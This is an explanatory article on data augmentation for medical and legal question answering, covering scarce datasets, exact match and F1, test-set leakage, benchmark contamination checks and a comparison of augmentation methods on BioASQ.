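# Data augmentation for question answering in medicine and law: methods, gains and misleading scores

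## Question answering, and why medicine and law have few training examples

Question answering is the field of language technology that develops programs to answer questions asked in ordinary language. A doctor might use one to find a drug dose in a patient's file, and a customer might use one to check whether a shop shares home addresses. Most of these programs learn from examples, each pairing a question with an answer from someone trustworthy. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of examples for general knowledge questions. In medicine and law they often have only a few thousand, sometimes a few hundred, because the people who can write them are expensive to hire and the documents are often confidential.

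Data augmentation is one way to cope with the shortage. It adds artificial training examples to a small set of real ones, either by altering the real ones or by having a program or a language model write new ones. Researchers have reported sizeable gains from it, but some are hard to interpret because artificial examples can raise a test score without making the model better at answering questions.

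### Three forms of the task

In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a passage, and answers by marking a stretch of words in the passage, called a span. *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022) collects questions about radiology reports, the written findings that accompany X-rays and scans. For the question "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?", the right span is "enlarged in size". Finding it takes a little medical knowledge, because the report has "heart" where the question has "cardiac silhouette". *PolicyQA* (Ahmad, Chi and colleagues, 2020) is a legal counterpart that uses website privacy policies. Given the question "Is my information shared with others?" and a passage about promotional offers in Amazon's policy, the model should mark "we do not give that business your name and address".

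A passage may also contain no answer. The RadQA team paired each question with two sections of the report, the detailed findings and the shorter impression, which gave 6,148 pairs. The dataset's download page, also titled *RadQA* (Soni and Roberts, 2022), lists 1,754 of those pairs as unanswerable. The heart question paired with the impression is one of them, because the impression in that report doesn't mention the heart's size.

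In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from a list of possible answers. "Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis?" would be multiple choice if it came with a list of four viruses that included Epstein–Barr. The question is from BioASQ, a yearly competition described in *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023), but there the system has to produce the name without a list. In law, *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,845 multiple-choice questions about the German civil code. A question in that style might ask what section 433 obliges a seller to do and list four duties, the right one being to hand over the goods and transfer ownership. Scoring only requires counting the correct choices, but blind guessing among four options already gets about a quarter of them right.

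In the free-text form, the model writes the answer in its own words. BioASQ, for example, includes the question "How does dabigatran therapy affect aPTT in patients with atrial fibrillation?", about the effect of a blood thinner on a test of clotting time, and the expert's reference answer is a paragraph. A German tenant might ask whether the rent falls while the heating is broken, and a good reply would explain the rule and cite section 536 of the civil code. Free text is probably closest to what people want, but it is the hardest form to grade. Bashir and colleagues used a language model, called a model judge, to grade free-text answers to 715 open questions on the civil code.

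### Training, tuning and testing

Almost everyone who builds a medical question-answering model starts with an already trained model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of one task. In *COVID-QA*, Möller, Reina and colleagues (2020) started with RoBERTa, a language model of modest size. It had already learned to mark answer spans from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a large general collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Möller's team then trained it further on 2,019 question–answer pairs about scientific articles, most of them on COVID-19.

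Every example has a gold answer, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. Usually an expert wrote or checked it, but gold answers produced by a program can be less reliable. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, examined emrQA, a very large clinical dataset whose makers filled question templates with existing annotations. They drew 50 questions about medication and had people mark the answers again. Only 26% of the stored answers were identical to the new ones, largely because the stored answers broke off in mid-sentence or included irrelevant text.

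Researchers divide the real examples into three sets. They train the model on the training set, choose settings on the development set, and keep the test set aside for the final measurement. *Data Augmentation for Biomedical Factoid Question Answering* (Pappas, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2022) used 2,848 training examples, 271 development examples and 296 test examples. No question appeared in more than one set, which guards against leakage, where information about test questions gets into the training data. Augmentation should add examples only to the training set.

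An artefact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people made it and lets a model score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, annotators who can see the answer while writing a question tend to reuse its words, so a model can answer correctly by matching words. Soni and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing their physicians only the referral, where the ordering doctor gives the reason for the scan, and hiding the rest of the report until the questions were written.

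### Exact match and F1

Two measures dominate extractive question answering, and Rajpurkar and colleagues set out the versions now in general use. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the gold answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the gold answer, with recall, the share of the gold answer's words that the model found:

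F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several gold answers, only the best match counts. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

In an example adapted from a clinical note in Yue and colleagues, a patient goes home on two drugs for high blood pressure, and the question is about the dose of atenolol. The gold answer is "atenolol 50mg daily", but the model selects "hydrochlorothiazide 25mg and atenolol 50mg daily". Exact match is zero because the two answers differ. Three of the model's six words are in the gold answer, so precision is 3/6. The model's answer includes all three gold words, so recall is 3/3. F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67.

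That score seems fair for an answer that contains the right dose and some extra words, but "atenolol 25mg daily", which gives half the prescribed dose, would also get 0.67. Two of its three words match, so precision and recall are both 2/3. F1 measures shared words, so a wrong number lowers it no more than a wrong preposition. A bare "50mg", which would satisfy most doctors, gets 0.5.

Exact match, by contrast, is too strict, especially when answers are long and reasonable people would start or stop the span in different places. Answers in COVID-QA average 13.9 words, against 3.2 in SQuAD. When Möller and colleagues fine-tuned their model, exact match rose about four points, from 21.84% to 25.90%, while F1 rose about ten, from 49.43 to 59.53 on a scale of 100. Bai, Harrigian and colleagues (2024), in *Give me Some Hard Questions*, added a looser measure for clinical records, which counts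 an answer as correct if it overlaps the gold span at all. They argue that a doctor may only need the system to highlight the right part of the record.

The physicians who worked on RadQA averaged an F1 of 84.52 against the agreed answers, so 100 is not a realistic ceiling for a model. The best model that Soni and colleagues tried in 2022 reached 63.55.

### Why examples are scarce

Expert time is the obvious reason medicine and law have few training examples. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write questions for SQuAD. The 15 volunteers who produced COVID-QA's question-answer pairs all needed at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences, and a medical doctor checked every pair. BioASQ has drawn on 21 experts since 2012. They add around 500 questions a year, and Krithara and colleagues reported a total of 4,721 in 2023.

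The best-known cost estimate for a legal dataset is for *CUAD* (2021), a collection of more than 500 contracts in which legal experts marked 41 types of clause, making over 13,000 annotations in all. Student annotators had 70 to 100 hours of training. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024), a benchmark built partly on those contracts, reports that the work took a year and more than 40 lawyers. *CUAD* is usually valued at over $2 million, assuming 9,283 pages, at least four readings of each, 5 to 10 minutes per reading and $500 an hour. Four readings at those speeds would cost between $1.5 million and $3.1 million. Because $500 is a lawyer's rate, the estimate is the cost of replacing the work at market prices and may be well above what anybody paid.

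Expert time is easier to save on writing the questions than on answering them. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), Ravichander, Black and colleagues paid crowdworkers $2 for every five questions about how a mobile app handles personal data. Seven people with legal training then searched the policies for answers. At least three of them answered each test question, because legal readers disagree. In a sample of 100 test questions, the experts agreed on the answers to 74.

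Patient privacy is a separate obstacle that money does not remove. Bai and colleagues reviewed ten clinical question-answering datasets and found four publicly available. One of the four was generated from templates and another had no gold answers, which left two for their study. Even publicly available datasets can restrict access. To download RadQA, a researcher must hold credentials with PhysioNet, the archive that hosts it, complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Such terms also restrict augmentation. Bai's team wanted to use the language model GPT-4o to write questions about patient records, and the licence required a version of the service that complies with HIPAA, the American law on health privacy.

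Legal text is often public, but the licence of a dataset made from it may still be a problem. GerLayQA, an earlier German dataset, pairs laypeople's questions with experts' answers from an internet forum. Bashir and colleagues consider its licence debatable, so they generated their training questions from statutes instead.

Examples are also hard to reuse in other countries. An answer that is correct under the German civil code may be wrong in Austria and is even more likely to be wrong in Texas, and most legal collections are in English. Medical answers vary less between countries, but language is as much of a problem. Soni and colleagues list a Portuguese clinical dataset of 18 questions on nine notes. Legal answers also go out of date. Ravichander and colleagues gathered their privacy policies before April 2018, when many companies had yet to rewrite them for the GDPR, the European data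 protection law, so a gold answer from that collection can accurately describe a policy that no longer applies.

The resulting datasets are small beside SQuAD:

| Dataset | Source | Texts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | Möller and colleagues | 147 scientific articles | 2,019 question–answer pairs |
| BioASQ, factoid questions | Pappas and colleagues | Snippets of biomedical articles | 941 questions, 3,415 examples |
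| RadQA | Soni and colleagues | 1,009 reports on 100 patients | 3,074 questions |
| PrivacyQA | Ravichander and colleagues | 35 app privacy policies | 1,750 questions |
| PolicyQA | Ahmad and colleagues | 115 website privacy policies | 714 distinct questions, 25,017 examples |
| SQuAD | Rajpurkar and colleagues | 536 Wikipedia articles | 107,785 questions |

A factoid question asks for a single thing, such as a gene or a disease. In the BioASQ row, one question yields several examples because the same answer appears in several snippets. PolicyQA reuses questions much more. Its annotators wrote generic questions for 258 combinations of data practice and attribute, then attached them to thousands of passages, so the training data has many passages but rather few question wordings.

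### How far the small datasets lie from large ones

A small medical dataset would be less of a problem if it used the same words in the same way as a large one, because a model could then be trained on the large one. In *QA Analysis in Medical and Legal Domains*, a survey of data augmentation in these two fields, Rachmat, Gerald and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much small datasets differ from larger ones. For medicine, they compared four small datasets with MedMCQA, which has 160,869 multiple-choice questions. For law, they compared three with the legal part of MMLU, a general test for language models.

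The datasets differ in how many distinct words they contain and how evenly they use them. The entropy of a vocabulary, H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the share of the text that the word w makes up, is high when a text spreads its use over many words and low when a few words make up most of it. MedMCQA has 275,944 distinct words and an entropy of 13.09 bits. COVID-QA has 6,062 distinct words and an entropy of 11.13 bits, and 709 of its words, about one in nine, never occur in MedMCQA. PolicyQA has the lowest entropy, 8.58 bits, equivalent to about 380 words used equally often, which is consistent with its reuse of questions. Some of these differences are due to size alone, since a small sample of text contains fewer distinct words than a large one.

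Only eight of the words missing from MedMCQA appear in both COVID-QA and CareQA, a set of healthcare questions. Extra examples from one area of medicine may therefore add little of the vocabulary used in another. In law, PolicyQA and PrivacyQA share 304 of the words missing from the MMLU questions, which is expected because both cover privacy policies.

To compare meaning, Rachmat and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to sentences so that similar sentences get similar lists. The similarity between each small medical dataset and MedMCQA peaked between 0.17 and 0.27, where 1 would mean that the embeddings point in the same direction. The legal datasets peaked between 0.72 and 0.75 against their own reference. The survey's explanation is that legal vocabulary is more uniform, but this is doubtful because the medical and legal figures come from different embedding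 models, and a score of 0.7 from one model does not necessarily mean greater similarity than 0.2 from another. The legal group also includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, most of them unrelated to law, yet it scored 0.72, almost the same as the privacy policies. The legal reference is also odd. It has about 3,790 questions, some of them on moral scenarios and public relations.

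The survey's dataset sizes also need checking. It says PolicyQA has "over 17,000" examples, which matches the size of the training set alone. It lists 7,137 question–answer pairs for PrivacyQA, but the original paper reports 1,750 questions and over 3,500 annotations.

Rachmat and colleagues sorted published work on augmentation by approach and left a direct comparison of the methods on each dataset as the next step. The gains they collect come from papers that used different models and test questions, so ranking the methods by those gains would be a mistake.

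### Who still fine-tunes small models

The largest general models now answer many medical and legal questions without any such training, but small models are still useful in 2026. Some hospital records are not allowed to leave the hospital, and a small model can run on the hospital's own machines. Cost is another reason to use small models. Bashir and colleagues fine-tuned models of 8 and 12 billion parameters in nine to ten hours each on a single graphics processor. Small models can also help in languages and settings where nobody has labelled any real data. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) presents thirteen case studies of this kind, including ambulance reports and nurses' shift handovers. The small fine-tuned models often performed about as well as general models given no examples, although most of the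 studies also used artificial messages for testing.

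## Setting aside test questions before generating data

A test score is informative only if the model did not train on the test questions or close copies of them. When people have written the whole dataset, carefully splitting it once into training and test sets is usually enough to prevent this. Augmentation makes the separation harder because every generated example derives from existing material, which may include a test question or the passage it was based on.

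It is safest to divide the real examples into training and test sets before generating data, and to give the generator only training material. That includes the sample questions in its prompt and the passages it writes about. Any model that filters the generated examples should also see only training material, since a filter trained on test questions would favour examples that resemble those questions. Before training the question-answering model, researchers delete any generated examples that are too similar to the test questions.

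### Splitting by patient, document or question

Real examples come in related groups, and a random split divides those groups between the training and test sets. RadQA's 3,074 questions, for example, concern only 100 patients, so assigning the questions at random one by one will put nearly every patient in both sets. The model may then answer a test question about an enlarged heart correctly because it trained on an earlier report about the same heart. A hospital wants to know how the model does on new patients, so all of a patient's questions should go in the same set.

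The unit to keep whole when dividing data into training and test sets depends on the source. For COVID-QA it would be the scientific article, because each article supplies about 14 questions. For BioASQ it is the question, which can recur with several snippets. For statutes it is usually the section. Bashir and colleagues, for example, prompted their generator for up to five client questions about each section of German law, all based on the same short text.

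In PolicyQA, both documents and questions repeat across examples. Splitting by website keeps the test policies out of the training data, but the same question wordings appear in both sets. This split is fine for testing a model that will answer stock questions about new policies, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle new questions. Medical models are used on new patients, but the civil code mostly stays the same, so a legal model in use will often get questions about sections it was trained on. A test on unseen sections is therefore harder than everyday use.

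Grouped splitting has a cost. A tenth of RadQA's patients is ten people, and one unusual patient among ten can noticeably move the score.

Splitting after augmentation distorts test scores more than splitting families of real examples, because the copies are more alike. Suppose a team rewords every question four times and then assigns the five versions at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. For a version in the test set, the chance that the other four are there too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The other 99.84% of test questions have at least one other version in the training set, with the same passage and the same answer. A model might train on "Has the heart grown?" with the answer "enlarged in size", then be tested on "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?" It can answer correctly by matching the report to the one in its training data and repeating the answer.

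The clearest measurements of this mistake come from classification, where F1 counts correctly labelled items instead of shared words. *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* sorts long social-media posts into six classes. When the researchers cut the posts into chunks and duplicated the rarer ones before splitting the data into training and test sets, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.960. When they split first, it reached 0.670. The much simpler logistic regression fell only from 0.686 to 0.658. The more flexible method gained more from the duplicates, so the leak widened XGBoost's lead from about 0.01 to 0.27.

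*Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* describes a similar case in medical imaging. Zeng and Zhang added rotated copies of cancerous tissue images before splitting the data into training and test sets. F1 was 86.4% on that test set but 77.1% on images from 30 patients they had kept apart. The first test set shared patients as well as rotated copies with the training set, so the difference cannot be attributed to the copies alone. Balanced accuracy, which gives cancerous and healthy tissue equal weight, hardly differed (85.3% against 84.6%).

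The training and test sets that come with a public dataset may already overlap. According to *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, one version of a public collection of eye scans had a 92% overlap between the two sets.

### How much a leak adds to the score

Let p be the share of test questions that leaked, a the model's accuracy on clean questions and m its accuracy on leaked ones. Then:

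observed accuracy = (1 − p)a + pm

With a = 60%, m = 95% and p = 15%, observed accuracy is 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 95 = 65.25%. The model appears 5.25 points better than it is, which is more than the four points of exact match that Möller's team gained by fine-tuning on COVID-QA.

Leaked test questions raise a model's score by p(m − a), where p is the share of test questions that leaked, m is the model's accuracy on those questions, and a is its true accuracy. Weaker models therefore gain more. If 15% of the questions leak and two models each answer 95% of those correctly, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would gain 5.25 points and one with 90% would gain only 0.75. The stronger model's lead would shrink from 30 points to 25.5.

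The formula assumes that the leaked questions would otherwise be as hard as the clean ones. In practice p is uncertain and m is often unknown. If a team can identify the leaked questions, it is better to leave them out and report accuracy on the rest.

### Generators that reproduce public benchmarks

A careful split does not protect against a generator that has already trained on the test questions. Large language models train on much of the web, where public benchmarks are widely posted, often with their answers. When asked for a new medical exam question, such a model may produce an old one in slightly different words. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data "benchmark contamination."

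If a model was trained on the benchmark before researchers fine-tuned it, its score is too high both with and without the generated examples, so much of the error cancels when they compare the two. But if the generator was trained on the benchmark, only the version fine-tuned on its output benefits, and the error inflates the reported gain from augmentation.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found reworded copies of test questions in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model. The copies matched 21 of the 164 tasks (12.8%) in HumanEval, a coding test. One of these tasks was to add up the numbers from 1 to n. A generator could easily have come up with it independently, but the effect on the score is the same. The rate was much lower for general knowledge. In WizardLM-Evol-Instruct,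 also written by a model, the team found rewordings of 75 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, the general test mentioned earlier. Medical and legal exam questions resemble MMLU more than they resemble coding exercises, so the lower rate is probably the better guide for them, at least when nobody asks the generator to imitate a particular exam.

There is some direct evidence of memorization in medicine. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, removed answer options from the training questions of MedQA, a benchmark drawn from the American medical licensing exam, and had models fill them in. The open model gpt-oss-20b reproduced 14.15% of the missing options word for word before fine-tuning on the benchmark and 18.76% afterwards. An older model, LLaMA 7B, reproduced 2.8%. A model with good medical knowledge can guess some options, such as another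 drug of the same class, so some of the 14% may not have been memorized.

### Training on reworded test questions

Yang's team also tested how much training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score. They had a strong language model rewrite the questions in a test set, checked each rewrite for text overlapping the original, and asked for another version whenever they found any. Then they trained the open model Llama 2 on the rewritten questions and tested it on the originals.

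On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 45.3% to 88.5% and the 13-billion-parameter version from 54.8% to 89.9% after training on reworded questions with the original answer options. When the team reworded the options too, the scores were 82.0% and 85.9%. Translating the questions into Chinese barely disguised them. The smaller model still scored 91.1% on the English test after training on Chinese questions with the original options.

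These are worst cases, since the models went through the rewritten test 16 times. An augmented training set would contain a few leaked copies among thousands of other examples, and the model might read each copy once or twice. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how high m can go than of its usual value. They also show that training on a reworded test question can help a model nearly as much as training on the original, so deleting verbatim copies is not enough.

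### Measurements on medical and legal benchmarks

Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of most large models, so recent work looks for indirect signs that a model has seen the test questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked twelve models to reconstruct 2,576 medical exam questions from the answer options alone. The models reconstructed between 9.3% and 26.8% of the questions. They answered those questions more accurately than the rest, by 7.4 points on average in multiple choice and by 14.5 points without options.

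Reconstruction is weak evidence of memory, and Nananukul and Kejriwal call it a proxy. Any doctor who saw four antidotes in a list of options could infer that the question was about poisoning without having seen it before. Easy questions are also probably easier both to reconstruct and to answer. If the whole difference did come from memory, p(m − a) for a model that reconstructs 26.8% of the questions would be 0.268 × 7.4, or about two points in multiple choice, and about four points without options. The true effect could be larger if models also remember questions that they fail to reconstruct. Even so, most of the score seems to come from elsewhere, because the largest group for every model was questions that it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

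In law, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, examined SARA, a public set of tax-law cases. They gave models a quiz in which one option was the original text of a case and others were machine-made rewordings. Because some models favour certain answer positions, the team corrected for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model picked the original, and pₑ is how often it picked the same position when none of the options was the original. If pₒ were 70% and pₑ were 10%, the estimate would be 0.67, or 67%. The estimates ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro. They don't measure the share of cases in a model's training data, and a model might pick the original because the rewordings read less naturally.

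The team then changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30% and recalculated the answers with a logic program. On yes-or-no questions that require calculation, GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 85%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 80%. GPT-5 may have partly memorised the old cases, but the new ones may also be harder, because their false statements missed the correct tax by only 1 to 5%. The team only reworded the questions without calculation, and GPT-5 scored 90% on both versions. That stability is poor evidence that GPT-5 hadn't seen the questions in training, because memorisation can help even after rewording, as the Llama experiments showed.

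Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They estimate that this adds four points to the average score. They multiply accuracy by the contaminated share and by a fixed 0.4, which in effect means they assume that m exceeds a by about 30 points. They also had GPT-4o reword questions to describe things instead of naming them, and average accuracy in law dropped from 63.5% to 43.7%. There were about 17 law questions, so the drop is three or four questions per model, and the indirect wording might also make the questions harder for a human lawyer.

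### What each check misses

| Check | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Verbatim copies | Copies with a single changed word |
| Shared word sequences | Copies with long unchanged stretches | Thorough rewordings and translations |
| Embedding similarity | Many rewordings | Translations, unless the embedding model covers both languages |
| Language model comparing pairs | Rewordings and translations | Copies that the preliminary search did not select |
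| Test questions newer than the models | Dependence on old public questions | Leaks through the researchers' own split |

Yang and colleagues compared three of these checks on pairs of MMLU questions, half of them rewordings of each other and half unrelated. They scored each check by F1, this time counting correctly flagged pairs. A search for shared sequences of ten words scored 0 on the rewordings, partly because their procedure had already removed rewordings with detectable overlap. The same search can also wrongly flag unrelated multiple-choice questions that share a set of options, such as "True, True" and "True, False".

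Embedding similarity did better, scoring 0.985 on rewordings in algebra and sociology and 0.805 in American history, but the same embedding model was almost useless on Chinese translations. It is also hard to choose a cut-off that suits every subject. A cut-off of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. Medicine and law may well have the same problem, since different questions about the same drug or statute use much the same vocabulary.

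The most reliable method used embeddings to find the training examples most similar to each test question, then had a strong language model judge whether any of them was the same question. F1 was between 0.94 and 0.99 on both rewordings and translations. The embedding search reduces computation because the language model has to compare only a few pairs per test question.

Even this method needs a definition of "the same question". Yang's team found maths problems in training and test sets that differed only in their numbers, and left open whether those count as contamination. A patient case in the training set that differs from a test case only in the patient's age raises the same doubt. Deleting it seems better, since losing one training example does little harm.

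Simpler checks remain common. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) generated radiology reports to train models that label findings. They deleted generated reports identical to real ones and looked for unusually high embedding similarities among the rest.

Researchers don't have to search a model's training data for test questions written after its training cutoff, the date at which that data ends. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) introduced a set of 105 questions from Brazilian bar exams held in 2024, after the known cutoffs of the models under test. In an augmentation study, the questions have to be newer than the cutoffs of both the generator and the model being fine-tuned. Such a test goes out of date once newer models have cutoffs later than its questions, and recent questions are few. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, had only small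 samples from after the cutoffs of the newest models.

Researchers can also split questions by exam year. Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, fine-tuned a model for Japanese law partly on its own correct answers to the 2019–2023 bar exams, and kept the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams for testing. Shin also reports results on a benchmark that overlaps the training years, but says it is not a clean test. To look for contamination in the original model, Shin tested it on old and new exams without access to legal texts. It averaged 83.4 of 175 points on the 2019–2023 exams and scored 88 on the 2026 exam, so the older exams gave it no visible advantage. However, repeated runs of one system on the same exam differed by 10 to 16 points, so this comparison could not reveal a false gain of 5.25 percentage points, or about nine points on this exam.

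### Separation and cleaning in MeditronFO

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, published a medical training pipeline with its data and code, so readers can follow each step of the separation. Part of the data consists of vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical patients that contain a trap or a difficult decision. Clinicians had written a pool of them for an evaluation platform called MOOVE. The team divided this pool into training and test vignettes and removed from the training part anything that overlapped with the test part. They then generated 24,061 new vignettes with gpt-oss-120b, each time giving it five randomly chosen training vignettes as examples of style and difficulty.

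Afterwards the team checked all 600,361 examples against the questions of every benchmark they planned to use, and also checked the vignettes against the MOOVE test set. The first stage flagged any example that shared a sequence of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test question. The second compared each flagged example with the test question token by token and deleted it if their length-adjusted difference was 0.5 or less. Examples that only shared a stock phrase with a test question were therefore kept.

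The check removed 4,197 examples, or 0.7%. Of these, 4,113 came from existing public datasets, mostly because those datasets included benchmark test questions. Only 84 were generated examples, 18 of them vignettes. The low number suggests that few generated examples were near-verbatim copies, but the check can miss thorough rewordings, which pass the first stage if they don't share eight tokens in a row with the original. Having a language model compare the closest pairs would be a useful addition, and with 516 test vignettes it would take little compute.

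The exam-style questions had less protection than the vignettes. For each exam-style question, the generator received five examples from the public datasets, which the paper describes as being cleaned after generation. About 1.9% of the examples in those datasets matched test questions. If these were still in the pool during generation, a prompt had about a 9% chance (1 − 0.981⁵) of containing at least one. The prompt included an instruction not to copy the examples, and the check found 59 exam-style questions that were too close to a test question. Cleaning the pool before drawing from it would have kept the matching test questions out of the prompts.

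## Making new examples by altering existing ones

Once the test questions have been set aside, the easiest way to get more training examples is to alter the ones experts have already written. A program rewords the question or the passage and keeps the expert's answer. The new example is useful only if that answer is still right, and in medicine and law one changed word can make it wrong.

### Four ways to alter an example

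Suppose a training example has the passage "She started apixaban after a scan showed a clot in her left leg." The question is "Which drug did she take for the clot in her left leg?" and the answer is "apixaban", a blood thinner.

Word substitution by embeddings swaps words for their near neighbours. Single words can have embeddings too, which a program such as word2vec learns from the words that tend to appear around each one. The substitution program accepts any neighbour whose embedding is similar enough. If "showed" has two acceptable neighbours ("revealed" and "demonstrated") and "clot" has one ("thrombus"), there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. One of them is the original, so the passage yields five new versions. In general, if the words of a passage have k₁, k₂, … kₙ acceptable neighbours, the number of new versions is:

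(k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1) … (kₙ + 1) − 1

Replacing a word with a near neighbour can reverse its meaning, because opposites such as "left" and "right" often appear in similar contexts. If the program changes "left" to "right" in a passage about a clot in the left leg, the question still asks about the left leg. A model trained on that example learns to ignore the side.

A masked language model predicts hidden words from the rest of the sentence. If the program hides "showed", the model might predict "revealed". The result usually reads well because the model uses the whole sentence, but a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. If the program hides "clot", the model might predict "fracture", which doctors don't treat with apixaban.

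Back-translation puts a text through machine translation into another language and back. By way of French, the passage might return as "She began taking apixaban after a scan revealed a clot in her left leg." This can change phrasing and word order as well as single words. If the passage has changed, the program has to find the answer again, because extractive training needs its exact position. Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, looked for the old answer word for word. Where that failed, they compared the first and last words of the answer with each word of the new sentence, using the two-letter sequences in both:

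similarity = sequences found in both words / sequences found in either word

If the question had been what the scan showed, the answer would be "clot", which contains the letter pairs cl, lo and ot. "Clots" has the same three plus ts, so the similarity is 3/4. "Thrombus" has none of them and scores 0, so the program would drop the example. The procedure therefore discards some of the synonyms that make back-translation useful. Rewording only the question avoids this problem.

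Adding surrounding sentences keeps the original wording. BioASQ's snippets are usually single sentences, so the program adds neighbouring ones from the source article. With two extra sentences there are three versions (two before, one on each side, or two after), and with four there are five. The uneven versions are needed because a model trained only on examples with the answer in the middle would learn to choose answers by position. In the clinical example, the sentence before might be "She had taken aspirin since March", which gives the model another drug to rule out. The expert's answer is normally still correct. However, if the next sentence were "A week later she switched to warfarin", the question would have a second right answer, which the training example would count as wrong.

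### Seven methods compared on BioASQ

In 2022, Pappas and colleagues tried all four methods and three others on BioASQ's factoid questions. Each example consisted of a question, a snippet and an answer. They started with an ALBERT language model that had already been fine-tuned on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions.

One of the other three methods used BioMRC, an artificial dataset in which the model must find, in an article's abstract, a term removed from its title. Another searched biomedical articles for new passages containing the answer to an existing question. The last used a question generator, a model that writes new questions about a passage.

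The team measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (precision-recall AUC). ALBERT gives each word a probability of beginning the answer and a probability of ending it, and marks the words whose probability exceeds a threshold. A high threshold favours precision because only the most probable words are marked, while a lower one marks more words and favours recall. The team varied the threshold, plotted precision against recall for each test example, and averaged the areas under the curves. A perfect score is 100, but the scores are not comparable with F1 or exact match.

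| Training on top of SQuAD | Examples added | Development score | Test score | Test score relative to 77.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.25 | 77.78 | – |
| Real BioASQ examples | – | 89.57 | 76.78 | −1.00 |
| Real + embedding substitution | 10,000 | 95.60 | 84.99 | +7.21 |
| Real + masked-model substitution | 50,000 | 94.45 | 82.76 | +4.98 |
| Real + BioMRC | 10,000 | 93.15 | 82.04 | +4.26 |
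| Real + surrounding sentences | 6,428 | 94.21 | 81.63 | +3.85 |
| Real + back-translation | 15,593 | 92.66 | 81.27 | +3.49 |
| Real + question generation | 50,000 | 90.69 | 80.26 | +2.48 |
| Real + search | 289 | 89.80 | 78.66 | +0.88 |

Embedding substitution, one of the simplest methods, outperformed the others by a wide margin. Pappas and colleagues report a gain of 8.2 points over the model fine-tuned on real BioASQ examples. But that model did slightly worse on the test set than ALBERT with no BioASQ training, so the gain over the better baseline is 7.21 points.

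Adding 2,848 expert examples raised the development score by nine points but, oddly, lowered the test score by one. One possible reason is that the team gave the fine-tuned models a new, untrained output layer. Some of the benefit of the added examples may have come from training that layer. If so, a team that kept the original layer would gain less.

The development scores are too optimistic. The score with embedding substitution drops 10.6 points between the development and test sets. The test questions are probably somewhat harder, since ALBERT without BioASQ training also drops, but only 2.5 points. Some of the remaining drop occurs because Pappas and colleagues chose their settings on the development set. The development questions may also happen to resemble the training questions more closely than the test questions do.

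The team set the random seed, which fixes the chance element in training, to 1 in every experiment and did not report repeated runs, so the paper doesn't show how much the scores would vary with another seed. The 296 triples in the test set probably represent only about 80 questions, at an average of 3.6 triples per question, so one question can move the score by more than a point. The search method added just 289 examples, yet its test score is 1.88 points above the fine-tuned baseline. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the third, fourth and fifth methods in the table are less than a point apart. Embedding substitution's lead is harder to attribute to chance, but the result still needs to be replicated.

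Adding more variants did not help. Embedding substitution reached a development score of 95.60 with 10,000 added examples and 95.22 with 100,000. Combining methods helped little. The best combination, which added surrounding sentences and BioMRC to the substituted examples, scored 85.18 on the test set, 0.19 points more than substitution alone. Training on 2,848 altered examples without any originals gave a development score of 95.56, six points higher than training on the same number of real ones. Varied wording may keep the model from memorising particular snippets, though this comparison too rests on single runs.

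Back-translation may deserve a slightly higher ranking. The final comparison used a version with French, Spanish and German, which scored 92.66 on the development set, but French alone had scored 92.95.

### Errors that did not spoil the gain

Pappas and colleagues print three sample passages with substituted words, and all three contain mistakes. In one, "antagonist" became "agonist", so a protein that blocks a signal is now described as activating it. The question was what process the protein regulates, and the answer, "bone metabolism", is still in the passage and still right. An example containing a false statement can still work for extractive question answering if the answer doesn't depend on that statement.

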